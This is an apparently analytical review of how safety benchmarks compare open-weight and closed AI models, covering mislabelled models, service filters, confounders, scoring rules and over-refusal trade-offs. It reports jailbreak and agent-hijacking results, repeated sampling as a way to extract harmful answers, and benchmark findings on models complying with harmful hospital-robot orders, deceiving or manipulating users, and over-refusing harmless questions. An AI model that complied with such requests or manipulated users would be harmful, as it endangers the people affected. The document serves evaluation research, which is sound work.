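The gap of a week or two matters because testers rush to try new models. Harmful requests sent to K3.1 Pro on 28 October tested a service that Moonshot could monitor and adjust. If researchers labelled the result "open-weight", they would attribute the effects of any filters Moonshot was running to open-weight models. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that the weights published in November were the same ones used in October. Researchers should therefore classify each result by test date and route of access, and repeat the test on the downloaded file. For forecasts of misuse, the promise to release the weights is enough reason to treat the model as open, since it will soon be impossible to recall them.

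### MME-Safety and the seventeenth model

*MME-Safety* (2026) shows how much one label can matter. Its benchmark has 3,801 pairs of images and questions for models that accept both. Some pairs are openly harmful, while in others the image and the question are each harmless and only the combination is dangerous. Shi, Lyu and colleagues tested 17 models, with GPT-4o as the judge, and reported a "prominent performance gap" in favour of closed-source models over open-source ones.

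The list of seven closed models includes Kimi-VL-A3B-T, where T stands for "thinking" because the model reasons at length before it answers. But Moonshot offers this model for download. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct*, links to the weights of both the ordinary and the thinking variant, and Voxel51's *moonshotai/Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking* gives the thinking variant's licence as MIT, one of the most permissive licences. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026), a study of how image-reading models cope with different writing systems, classifies the ordinary variant as open-weight and reports running it on local hardware.

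Shi and colleagues don't count Kimi-VL as open-source, which looks like a simple mistake. Any rule about licences that excluded Kimi-VL would also exclude Llama 3.2, which has a more restrictive licence and which they do count as open-source. They may have used Kimi-VL through a hosted service and classified models by how they accessed them, but they don't give that reason where they list the models.

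Its effect is easy to work out from their harmful rates for final answers. The ten models listed as open average 27.8% and the seven listed as closed average 21.1%, a gap of 6.7 points. Kimi-VL's own rate is 36.8%, the worst in the closed group. Moving a model with rate x from closed to open changes the gap by

change = (x − open mean) ÷ (open models + 1) + (x − closed mean) ÷ (closed models − 1)

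which here is (36.8 − 27.8) ÷ 11 + (36.8 − 21.1) ÷ 6, or about 0.8 + 2.6 = 3.4 points. Most of the change comes from the closed group, because it is smaller and each member counts for more.

| Kimi-VL counted as | Gap between means (points) | Gap between medians (points) |
|---|---|---|
| closed, as published | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| left out | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| open-weight | 10.1 | 13.9 |

Correcting one label out of 17 increases the gap between means by half. This strengthens the paper's conclusion, so the error had not made the closed models look better. The direction of the gap is the same in all six specifications, which is mildly reassuring. But the rates for individual open-weight models range from 11.3% to 55.6%, and the lowest of these, for Alibaba's Qwen3VL-235B, is also the lowest in the study. Someone choosing a model from this list would learn far more from the model's own rate than from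 whether it is open-weight or closed.

### A bare model against a full service

Even when the models are sorted correctly, the two groups differ in kind. Michaelov and colleagues define an open-weight model as a model, but a closed one as a whole system that turns input text into output text by a hidden procedure. That procedure may include filters, hidden instructions, web search, and more than one language model. Ordinary laboratory practice follows the same division. In the study of writing systems, for instance, the researchers ran GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and Grok through their providers' services and the six open-weight models on local hardware.

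A little arithmetic shows what this can do to a safety comparison. Let b be the share of harmful requests that the bare model carries out, and f the share of those answers that the service's filters block. Then

harmful compliance rate of the service = b × (1 − f)

Suppose an open-weight model and a closed one each carry out 20% of harmful requests without filters, and the closed model's service blocks 60% of the harmful answers. A researcher would measure 20% for the open-weight model and 8% for the closed one, a gap of 12 points between two equally well-trained models. If the closed model's unfiltered rate were 30%, the researcher would measure 12%, and the closed model would look safer than the open-weight one even though it refuses less. Nobody outside the company can work out the unfiltered rate from the measured one, because a measured 12% could also come from a model with a 12% rate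 and no filters, or from one with a 60% rate and filters that block 80% of harmful answers. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem and know of no reliable way for outsiders to solve it. Providers could solve it by hosting the model without the surrounding system, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3.

Whether it is a mistake to compare an unfiltered open-weight model with a filtered closed service depends on the question. Basdevant and colleagues hold that safety measures are better seen as an attribute of the system than of the model, and someone choosing a chatbot for a school wants to know about the system. The fair comparison for the school is between two services, with the open-weight model behind the filters that a competent host would add. (Meta publishes one such filter model, called Llama Guard.) A researcher who wants to know which developers train their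 models better needs to compare the models without filters, which usually requires the closed developer's cooperation. For the added-harm claim, comparing the unfiltered model with the filtered service is the natural starting point, since a criminal can choose between them. The comparison becomes an error when a paper reports the resulting gap as a difference in training.

A like-for-like test should also give both models the same tools, the same limit on answer length and, as far as the provider allows, the same opening instructions or none. It should report the settings that control how randomly each model picks its words, because closed services often don't disclose theirs and may not let users fix them completely. Researchers also have to decide how to score a request when a filter returns an error message instead of an answer. Suppose a service blocks 100 of 400 harmful requests and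 the model carries out 30 of the other 300. Counting the blocked requests as refusals gives a compliance rate of 7.5%. Dropping them as missing data gives 10%, but leaves out the cases in which the service's safeguards worked. The two rules give the same rate for a model without filters, so the choice of rule can change the gap between the two models by 2.5 points.

### Results that expire

A provider can change a closed model overnight without announcing it, whereas a downloaded model file stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues cite research in which the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since gone offline, so nobody can rerun the test. Some providers offer dated versions (GPT-4o had three), but Michaelov and colleagues found none that combined exact versions with lasting access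 and trustworthy assurances that nothing else had changed.

Safety results go out of date especially quickly, because a provider that reads about a successful jailbreak will try to block it. This protects users but makes it harder to compare results over time. If one team finds a harmful compliance rate of 10% and a second team later finds 4%, the first team may have made a mistake or the provider may have fixed the problem, and the second team can't tell which from the scores alone. Papers that reuse an old score for a closed model and compare it with a new score for an open-weight one can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of any fixes made since the old score was measured.

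Results from open-weight models can also be hard to reproduce. A developer can replace the files in its repository or take them down, and different hardware or software can alter the answers slightly, so careful researchers keep their own copy of the model and publish their code. That copy can serve as a control. Suppose a team sends the same hundred requests to an open-weight and a closed model at the start of a study and again three months later. If the open-weight model scores 15% both times and the closed one falls from 10% to 6%, the closed service has probably changed. If both rates fall by a similar amount, the more likely cause is a change in the judge, which is often a closed model itself.

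## Does the answer depend on which models are compared?

A group's average harmful compliance rate depends on which models are in the group. Two teams can use the same definition of open-weight, the same requests and the same judge, and still report different gaps because one tested small models from 2024 and the other tested large ones from 2026. Researchers can't test every open-weight model, since anyone with a copy of one can publish a new variant. They have to choose a sample, and some published conclusions change with that choice.

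### A robot in a hospital room

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) found an unusually wide gap. The study tested 72 models on planning what a robot should do in a simulated patient room. Each model received a description of the room (three patients, a nurse, a visitor and various machines), a list of the robot's 11 skills and one instruction. It could answer with a command for the robot or decline.

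The 270 harmful instructions covered nine kinds of misconduct, with 30 for each. They included telling the robot to ignore an emergency alarm, give patient A the medicine labelled for patient B, push a patient out of bed, and take all the controlled drugs from the medication cart. A judge model checked each response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The study's harmful compliance rate is the share of responses that broke at least one principle.

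The median rate of harmful compliance was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones, a gap of 49 points. The middle half of the closed group fell below the open-weight median. Over-refusal had no clear relation to harmful compliance across the 72 models, so the closed models didn't get their lower rates by refusing everything.

### Which models are in each group

The closed models come from three companies. OpenAI's models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, Anthropic's from Claude 4 to Claude 4.6, and Google's from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1, plus a Gemini model made for robots. All the Claude and Gemini models date from 2025 or 2026.

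The open-weight group is far more mixed. It includes Meta's Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 (all from 2024), several generations of Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi-4, and DeepSeek V3.2. The models range from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters. Fourteen of the 46 are medical fine-tunes of Llama, Qwen or Gemma.

The medical training itself made little difference on average. When Nakao and Takemoto compared each medical model with the general model it came from, the medical versions scored an average of 3.4 points lower, and only seven of the 14 improved. But most of the medical models descend from Llama, so including them gives Llama more weight. The Llama family, which dates from 2024, supplies 17 of the 46 open-weight models, partly because other teams built on it. It has the worst record of any family with several models, averaging 80.7%, with no model below 60%.

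Whether this is a bad sample depends on the purpose of the comparison. For a hospital whose privacy rules leave it little choice but an open-weight model, a situation that Nakao and Takemoto consider common, small models and medical fine-tunes belong in the sample. A comparison of the best open-weight models with the best closed ones would leave out most of these small models and fine-tunes. A comparison of the models people use would weight each one by its number of users, whereas a plain average counts a 0.6-billion-parameter model as much as DeepSeek V3.2. The safety gap between open-weight and closed models could easily differ across these three estimands.

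### How much could size and date explain?

A confounder is something that differs between the groups and also affects safety. Release date is an obvious candidate, because developers have got better at refusal training and newer models benefit from it. Size is another, since larger models may be better at recognising that an innocent-sounding instruction is harmful. The developer matters too, through its refusal policy and the money it spends on safety. If the closed group is newer, larger and richer, the raw gap includes all of that:

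raw gap = gap between otherwise similar models + part due to other differences

Nakao and Takemoto used a regression to estimate the effects of model size and release date. Among open-weight models, a release date one standard deviation later was associated with a rate 13.0 points lower (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average). A size one standard deviation larger, on a logarithmic scale, was associated with a rate 10.5 points lower. After accounting for both, a model's family explained almost nothing more, though this is weak evidence because it comes from only four families.

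This regression covers 45 open-weight models and no closed ones, because developers of closed models don't publish model sizes. It therefore gives no adjusted gap between open and closed models. It also leaves out DeepSeek V3.2, the largest open-weight model in the study and probably the one most like a closed flagship, because Nakao and Takemoto dropped any family with only one member.

A rough calculation shows how much is at stake. The family averages imply a mean rate of 28.2% for the closed models and 69.2% for the open-weight ones, which is a gap of 41.0 points (smaller than the gap between medians). If the regression's two effects also hold for closed models, then

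part due to size and date = 13.0 × d + 10.5 × s

where d and s are the numbers of standard deviations by which the average closed model is newer and larger. If both are 1, size and date account for 23.5 points and leave a gap of 17.5. If both are 1.75, they account for the whole gap. Anyone can work out d from public release dates, but only the companies know s. The calculation also assumes that a straight line fitted to mostly small and middling models still holds for very large ones, which is doubtful.

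There is good evidence that release date alone does not explain the gap. Nakao and Takemoto plotted the rates against release date and fitted a separate trend line to each group. Both lines fell at a similar pace, and the closed line stayed lower from early 2024 to April 2026, so an open-weight model tended to comply more often than a closed model of the same age. The early part of the closed line is the least reliable, because before 2025 it rests entirely on OpenAI's models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a rate of 93.3%. For the later period, model size would have to explain most of the remaining gap. It might, but the closed group also includes cheaper and presumably smaller models such as Claude Haiku.

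### Leaving out one developer at a time

A simple check is to remove each developer in turn and see whether the result still holds. Nakao and Takemoto report enough averages for a rough version of this check. Claude's seven models average 13.5%, Gemini's seven average 28.0%, and the 12 GPT models average 36.9%.

| Developer left out | Closed mean (%) | Open-weight mean (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
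| none | 28.2 | 69.2 | 41.0 |
| OpenAI | 20.8 | 69.2 | 48.4 |
| Anthropic | 33.6 | 69.2 | 35.6 |
| Meta, with the medical versions of Llama | 28.2 | 62.5 | 34.3 |
| Anthropic and Meta | 33.6 | 62.5 | 28.9 |

Leaving out Google removes models from both groups and gives a gap of about 42 points. The gap doesn't depend on any single developer, and it is still 29 points without both the closed family that scored best and the large open-weight family that scored worst. This makes the finding robust by the standards of this literature. However, the paper's statistical test overstates the certainty because it treats 72 related models as independent. A test that allowed for clustering by shuffling the open-weight and closed labels among the eight families could not give a p-value below 1/56, or about 2%.

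This check can't detect a problem that all the developers share. For example, if every closed company's models are larger than most open-weight ones, the remaining closed models will still be larger after one company is removed from the comparison.

Google makes both kinds of model, which allows another check. Its open-weight Gemma models average 64.4% and its closed Gemini models 28.0%, a gap of 36 points. But Gemma and Gemini differ in more than openness. The Gemma group includes a model with only one billion parameters, which complied with more than 80% of the instructions, and the group's rates vary about three times as much as Gemini's. Nakao and Takemoto also turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, but they couldn't for the Gemini Pro models. It would be fairest to compare the largest Gemma with a Gemini of the same size, but Google doesn't publish Gemini's size. OpenAI's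 models would have allowed a second comparison, but its open-weight model, gpt-oss, isn't among the 72.

### When one model stands for all open models

Other studies have samples so small that the leave-one-out check would leave nothing to compare. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built working imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and attacked AI agents that used them. Agents are models connected to tools so that they can act. Direct attacks, in which the user gives the malicious order, succeeded most often against DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in an agent program called OpenClaw (59.6% of the time).

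Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open-source models are much more susceptible to direct misuse than agents built on closed models, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the only open-weight model they name when they state this finding. The finding is good evidence about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at least when it runs in the agent program OpenClaw. The program is a confounder because the study also ran Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent kits of Google and OpenAI, and a program can add its own warnings and restrictions. When the attack came from a third party, hidden in an email or a tool, Google's agent kit was the most vulnerable, at 55.7%. A fair test would run several open-weight and closed models inside the same program.

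Research on the security of generated code shows what can happen when somebody adds more families. The danger here is different from compliance with harmful requests. A programmer asks for an ordinary function, and the model writes one that works but lets an attacker in. Researchers run each program through a functional test and a simulated attack, then calculate

insecure share = share of programs that work − share that work and withstand the attack

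Alfonso Cannavale and colleagues tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. Across versions, the share of insecure programs fell significantly for the two closed families but not for Llama, the only open-weight family in the study. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, then used the same 119 programming tasks to test 32 models from two closed and five open-weight families. They generated 100 programs per task with each model, or 380,800 in all, and concluded that code security did not separate the open-weight families from the closed ones.

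Among the newest flagship models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest insecure share, at 13%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 28%. Both are closed models, and all five open-weight families fell between them. In the earlier study, Llama 4 Scout had an insecure share of 29.6%, only slightly worse than Gemini's.

| Family | Weights | Change in insecure share, first to newest flagship (points) |
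|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | closed | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | open | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | open | −5.6 |
| Qwen | open | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | open | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | open | −3.7 |
| Google | closed | −2.7 (not significant) |

Santos de Moura and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the earlier study mainly to the choice of model families, and they are probably right that one family can't represent all open-weight models. But they include only two closed families. They would have found that closed models improve fastest if they had included only OpenAI, and slowest if they had included only Google. The table also doesn't show which family improves faster per year, because OpenAI's three flagships span 26 months and MiniMax's span less than six.

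Most individual weaknesses also don't separate the open-weight models from the closed ones. OpenAI's newest flagship wrote no code vulnerable to cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a malicious script in a web page. DeepSeek and MiniMax reduced that weakness sharply, while Qwen didn't improve and Moonshot got worse. Santos de Moura and colleagues found only one weakness, improper checking of cryptographic signatures, that improved in the closed families without a comparable gain in the open-weight ones.

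The study also has some of the best evidence that size can confound a comparison, because it compares large and small models that the same company released at about the same time. Thirteen of the 22 comparisons showed no significant difference. In eight of the other nine, the smaller model wrote less secure code. A researcher who tests small open-weight models against closed flagships will sometimes mistake this effect of size for an effect of openness.

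Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDialBench*, provide a case in which the sample seems to favour the open-weight side. They put 19 models through more than 4,000 conversations of three to ten turns, in Chinese and English, in which the user gradually works towards something harmful. A judge model gave each model 18 scores out of 10, for three abilities on each of six topics. The paper lists four closed models, although one of them, DeepSeek-R1, has public weights. (One of the 15 open-weight models took only the English test and isn't in the main results.)

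The average of all 18 scores is 7.43 for the open-weight group and 7.31 for the closed group, so the open-weight models look slightly safer. Correctly counting DeepSeek-R1 as open-weight barely changes this. But the lead comes from the older open-weight models. On legal topics, 11 older models never score below 7.75, while the three most recent open-weight models, two Qwen2.5 models and QwQ-32B, never score above 7.70. Neither do the four models listed as closed. A gap this consistent could as easily come from a change in the testing procedure as from the models. If the open-weight group includes only the three recent models and DeepSeek-R1, the closed group leads by 7.30 to 7.26. Neither difference is large enough to matter, but which group leads depends on whether it is fair to compare a model like Baichuan2, from 2023, with o3-mini.

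### China, America and openness

The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, so a comparison between countries can easily be mistaken for one between open and closed models. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI used a common jailbreak to send them overtly malicious requests. The most secure of the three, R1-0528, responded to 94% of the requests, while the American reference models responded to 8%.

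The 86-point gap is between DeepSeek's models and a group of American models that includes both open and closed ones. All three DeepSeek models are open-weight, but so is gpt-oss, which was in the American reference group with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4. If all four counted equally towards the 8%, gpt-oss responded to at most 32% of the requests, even if the others refused every one. The real figure may be much lower. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models. Publishing the weights therefore doesn't seem to have made gpt-oss as compliant as DeepSeek's models.

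A lack of ability doesn't explain the difference either. In a table that CAISI published with a later evaluation, gpt-oss and R1-0528 have similar scores on a software engineering test (42.6% and 44.6%) and a mathematics test (72.9% and 73.3%). Both are open-weight and they came out within three months of each other, so they differ mainly in their developer, including its country and its safety training. CAISI's other headline result is that R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than American "frontier" models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert it from the user's task. The word "frontier" may exclude gpt-oss, in which case this result does compare an open-weight Chinese model with closed American ones.

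CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the safeguards of open-weight models from Z.ai and DeepSeek, both Chinese, against those of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both American. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters that a host might add, and tested the American models through their public services with the filters on. Country, openness and filters all change together, so no statistical method could separate their effects. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without the filters. Running the safeguard tests on those versions too would have shown how much of the gap in safeguard results came from the filters.

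Even so, the results don't divide neatly between open and closed models. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests about hacking, with or without a jailbreak, and none of CAISI's publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It seemed more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models. But it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, and it never refused in ten tasks where CAISI asked it to develop working software exploits without using openly malicious wording. A study with GLM-5.2 as its only open-weight model would reach a different conclusion from one that used DeepSeek.

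Nakao and Takemoto's data give some reason to doubt that the developer's country explains the whole gap between open-weight and closed models. All the closed models in their study come from American developers, but so do most of the open-weight ones, and Meta's Llama models complied more often (80.7%) than Alibaba's Qwen models (63.4%).

### Matching, and why it is hard

The usual remedy for confounding is matching. The researcher pairs each open-weight model with a closed one of the same age and ability, drops models that have no match, and averages the differences in safety within the pairs. This method doesn't assume that safety changes linearly with age or ability, and readers can inspect the pairs and object to them.

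Hardly any open and closed models at the frontier match in both ability and age. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performs about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. So researchers have to compare an open model with either an older closed model of equal ability or a more capable closed model of the same age.

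Matching on ability and matching on date probably bias the result in opposite directions. If safety training improves over time, as the hospital study suggests, matching on ability favours the open-weight model, which had several more months to benefit. Matching on date favours the closed model if more capable models are also better at refusing. It is better to report both gaps than to choose between them, and if they agree, the lag doesn't matter much. The problem is milder for older and smaller models, because there are more of them to choose from.

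Strict criteria also quickly leave few models to compare. To compare the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of a similar American model, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only one. A safety comparison based on one pair has the same weakness as DTap's conclusion about open-source models, even if the researcher chose the pair carefully.

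It can also make sense to compare models without matching them. If open-weight models are less safe only because their developers have less money and build smaller models, adjusting for size makes the gap disappear. But a school that picks an open-weight model from those available would still get a smaller, less safe model, so it needs the unadjusted comparison.

### Models that never reach the comparison

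Researchers can test only the versions that developers release, and a developer may have tried many others first. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, recall that before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on a public ranking platform and published the best. Every test score includes some luck, so the best of many scores is usually a lucky one. If the variants are in fact equally good, choosing the best of k flatters the published score by about

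σ × √(1 − ρ) × e(k)

where σ is the chance error in one score and ρ measures how far the variants' errors move together. The last factor, e(k), grows slowly with the number of tries and is about 2.0 for 27 of them. With 400 harmful requests and a true rate of 15%, σ is about 1.8 points. Yang and Chen measured ρ in a family of closely related models and got 0.46 or 0.92, depending on how they modelled the sampling of test questions. A developer that picked the best of 27 variants on such a safety test would therefore look about 2.6 points safer than it should in the first case and 1 point safer in the second.

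Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, or whether it chose among them for safety, popularity or ability, and closed developers can select variants in the same way. This selection inflates scores by far too little to explain a gap of 41 points, but it could easily decide which of two similar models ranks higher. Such rankings are often unreliable anyway. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on a well-known leaderboard for the general ability of open models, and in 391 of them the difference was too small to rule out chance, even before allowing for hidden variants.

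## Does the answer depend on which measure of safety is used?

Researchers who agree on which models are open can still compute different safety gaps between open and closed models from the same set of answers. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked 8 open-weight and 11 closed language models 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 disciplines, including chemistry, medicine and law. The open-weight models were about 50% more harmful than the closed ones by one of the paper's measures and about 5% more harmful by another.

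### Harm per question and harm per answer

The judge was a language model with access to web search. It scored each answer as

S = H × R × (E + N) ÷ 8

H is the hazard of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it answered. E, from 1 to 4, measures how completely the answer would let someone carry out the task. N, from 1 to 4, measures how hard the information would be to find elsewhere. A refusal therefore scores 0, and an answer scores 5 if H, E and N are all at their maximum.

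The harm per question is the average of S over all questions, and the harm per answer is the average over only the questions the model did not refuse.

| | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per question | 1.414 | 0.936 |
| Harm per answer | 2.626 | 2.491 |
| Harmful questions refused | 44.0% | 58.2% |

For any one model, the three rows are connected:

harm per question = share of questions answered × harm per answer

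With the group averages, this gives 0.560 × 2.626 = 1.47 for the open-weight models and 0.418 × 2.491 = 1.04 for the closed ones. The published figures are slightly lower because they are averages of the individual models' products. If the open-weight models had refused as often as the closed ones, but their answers had stayed as harmful as they were, their figure would have been 0.418 × 2.626 = 1.10. The difference in refusal rates therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap.

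Harm per question suits someone choosing a model for the public to use unmodified, since a refusal protects people no matter what the model would otherwise have written. Harm per answer matters if refusals might fail. They fail more often when a model runs inside a research agent, a program that has the model search the web and write a report. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of the harmful questions when run alone but only 45.0% as part of o3 Deep Research. Its harm per question rose from 0.597 to 1.601, although its harm per answer fell slightly.

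The choice of measure can nearly reverse a model's ranking. Of the 19 models, o3 had the lowest harm per question and the second-highest harm per answer. GPT-5.4, from the same company, refused only 18.8% of the questions and had the lowest harm per answer, but its harm per question (1.440) was slightly above the open-weight average. Li and colleagues conclude that whether a model is open or closed is a poor predictor of its safety. That is fair for harm per answer but seems too strong for harm per question, where nine of the 11 closed models score below 1.2 and only two of the eight open-weight models do.

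Average harm per answer can also mislead, because each model's refusals determine which questions count towards its score. Suppose two models would write identical answers to 100 questions, and half of those answers would score 1 and half 4. The first model refuses nothing and averages 2.5. The second refuses 40 of the questions whose answers would score 1, so it averages 3.5 and looks more dangerous, even though it gave only 60 of the same 100 answers. If it had instead refused 40 of the questions whose answers would score 4, it would average 1.5. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing models only on questions that both answered, or by reporting results separately for each level of hazard.

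The published figures suggest that the problem is mild here. Dividing a model's harm per answer by its average E + N roughly isolates the contribution of the questions' hazard, and this ratio barely varies across the 19 models (0.62 to 0.65). The models therefore probably answered questions of similar average hazard, though questions of similar hazard can still differ in how easily they yield a usable recipe. For most models, the ratio implies an average H slightly above 5, the top of the scale, so the table does not quite fit the formula.

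### Counting harmful answers or weighing them

Most benchmarks report only the harmful compliance rate. Suppose an open-weight model answers 30 of 100 harmful requests, with a harm of 1 per answer, while a closed model answers 10, with a harm of 4 per answer. The open-weight model's rate is three times as high, but its total harm is 30, compared with 40 for the closed model.

A rate also depends on whether the requests are really harmful, because a model that answers harmless ones gets a worse rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large jailbreak study and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy.

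Severity scores reduce this problem but require more judgement. Three doctoral candidates each rated 173 answers for Li and colleagues. Their agreement was 0.57 on a single overall harm score, 0.81 on E and 0.77 on N, where 1 is perfect. Rating the parts separately evidently improves agreement, but researchers then have to choose how to combine them. Li and colleagues argue that E and N are both necessary for real harm, which would be a reason to multiply them, but their formula adds them. A fully usable recipe that everyone already knows (E = 4, N = 1) therefore gets 5/8 of the maximum score for its question, whereas multiplying would give it 4/16.

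### Text alone or text with images

In *DeepSight*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a wider safety gap between closed and open-weight models on benchmarks that combine images with text than on text alone. Averaged over the text benchmarks, closed models gave safe answers 72.6% of the time and open-weight models 71.6%. On the benchmarks that combine images with text, the figures were 60.0% and 54.5%. The researchers suggest that training a model to refuse across both media takes more data, testing and engineering, which would favour richer developers.

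But the two comparisons use almost entirely different open-weight models. Both include the same five closed models, but Google's Gemma 3 is the only open-weight model that appears in both, out of nine in the text comparison and eight in the image comparison. The tests also differ. For example, the text set includes two benchmarks of whether a model makes things up, and the image set has nothing similar. The wider gap could come from images, from weaker open-weight models or from harder questions.

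Shi and colleagues also found a gap in favour of closed models on image-and-text questions, and it widened once Kimi-VL was placed in the correct group. *MSTS* (2025), a test suite that pairs harmless-looking text with images that make it dangerous, reports that commercial models were generally safe and that some open ones had clear problems. The gap on questions with images therefore appears in other benchmarks too. It is harder to establish whether adding an image widens the gap, because that requires asking the same question with and without the image.

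Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, tested two closed models and three open-weight ones on a Japanese version of *MSTS*, with and without images. Human raters scored the answers from 1 (a severe safety violation) to 5 (safe and highly informative), with 3 for an answer that is safe but useless. The closed models did better overall. Adding the image hardly changed the violation rate of the open-weight models and slightly raised that of the closed ones, so the gap in violation rates did not widen.

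The answers were less useful with images. Over all five models, the violation rate was about 10.7% with or without images, while the share of answers scoring 4 or 5 fell from about 67% to 48%. Every open-weight model responded appropriately to a text question about jumping in front of a train, but gave a short, empty reply when the question used "this" with a photograph of a train. *MSTS* calls some open models "safe by accident" because they fail to understand the prompt. With only 80 prompts per model, Noe and colleagues could have missed a modest change in violations, but their paired design is better suited to the question than DeepSight's.

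Other paired tests give conflicting results on the effect of images. In *SafeMT* (2025), replacing each image with a detailed description made every model safer except the open-weight Llama-3.2-90B-Vision. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) reports that stronger models were better at detecting danger when given the image.

### The average or the worst category

An overall score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one model carries out 10% of harmful requests in each of five categories, and another carries out 2% in four of them and 42% in the fifth, weapons. Both average 10%, so a developer that looked only at the average would see no reason to prefer the first model.

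Zhang and colleagues also ran 14 text models through nine tests of what they call frontier risks, such as deceiving people, hiding abilities and manipulating users. Their published scores, averaged by group, are 69.8% for the closed models and 68.2% for the open-weight models. The closed models score higher on seven of the nine tests, but the open-weight models score about 10 points higher on a test of reasoning under pressure, the largest gap on any test.

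All 14 models did worst on manipulation, so judging each model by its weakest category means comparing manipulation scores. These average 18.0% for the closed models and 19.3% for the open-weight ones. This puts the open-weight models ahead instead of the closed ones, but neither group's lead is large enough to mean much with so few models. The individual scores matter more than these averages. Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking has the best overall score but a safety rate of only 1.1% on manipulation, which ties it for last.

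The appropriate summary depends on how the harms add up. Averaging makes sense for a company that expects a mixture of minor abuses. For a government worried about one catastrophic category, high scores on the other eight do not make up for a low score on that one.

### One attempt or many

Most models pick their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on the next try. If a model carries out a request with probability p each time, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

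1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a closed model has a 5% chance of carrying out any harmful request each time it is asked, while an open-weight model always carries out the same 10% of requests and never carries out the rest. With one attempt per request, the open-weight model looks twice as bad. With ten attempts per request, the open-weight model still carries out 10% of requests, but the closed model carries out about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) at least once. The average over single attempts doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of model.

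Chouldechova and colleagues showed the effect in two Llama 2 models. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts at each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. About 20% of answers were harmful at nearly every setting. But the chance that at least one of a prompt's 49 answers was harmful rose as the settings became more random, because many prompts that had almost never produced a harmful answer began to do so occasionally. In another experiment, they sent 160 plain prompts to the smaller model 50 times each, and 83% of the prompts produced at least one harmful answer. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88%, as scored by a slightly different judge, so much of the apparent effectiveness of jailbreaks may come from repeated attempts.

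Some published comparisons set a success rate over many attempts against a success rate for a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival method, but its own jailbreak was given 392 answers per prompt and the rival only one. With 392 tries, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once.

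Giving open-weight and closed models the same number of attempts, K, is fair but not necessarily realistic. Someone with a downloaded copy can choose the most random settings and repeat a request for hours, while a closed provider can restrict the settings and may notice the repetition. K should be the same for both models when testing how well developers trained them, but larger for the open-weight model when testing what a persistent criminal could get, which will probably widen the gap. The second test also assumes that the criminal can recognise the one good answer among many, which is easier for a phishing email than for a chemical synthesis.

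### Counting over-refusal

Researchers have usually measured safety as refusal, but according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), they have recently also assessed whether a safe answer is helpful, for instance whether it explains why the model declined. A related approach is to count over-refusals.

Li and colleagues wrote 600 harmless questions that reuse alarming words from the harmful ones, such as how an emergency department should isolate a patient exposed to anthrax. Their published figures give an average over-refusal rate of 23.9% for the open-weight models and 32.8% for the closed ones. So the closed models refused 14.2 points more of the harmful questions and 8.9 points more of the harmless ones. If w is the weight a researcher gives to refusing harmful questions, and 1 − w the weight for answering harmless ones, then

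lead of the closed group = w × 14.2 − (1 − w) × 8.9

With equal weights, the lead shrinks to about 2.6 points, and the open-weight group is ahead when w is below about 0.39. Someone worried about chemical weapons would set w close to 1, while a hospital whose staff are the only users might set it well below 0.5. The data can't determine the right value of w, so a study should report both rates before combining them.

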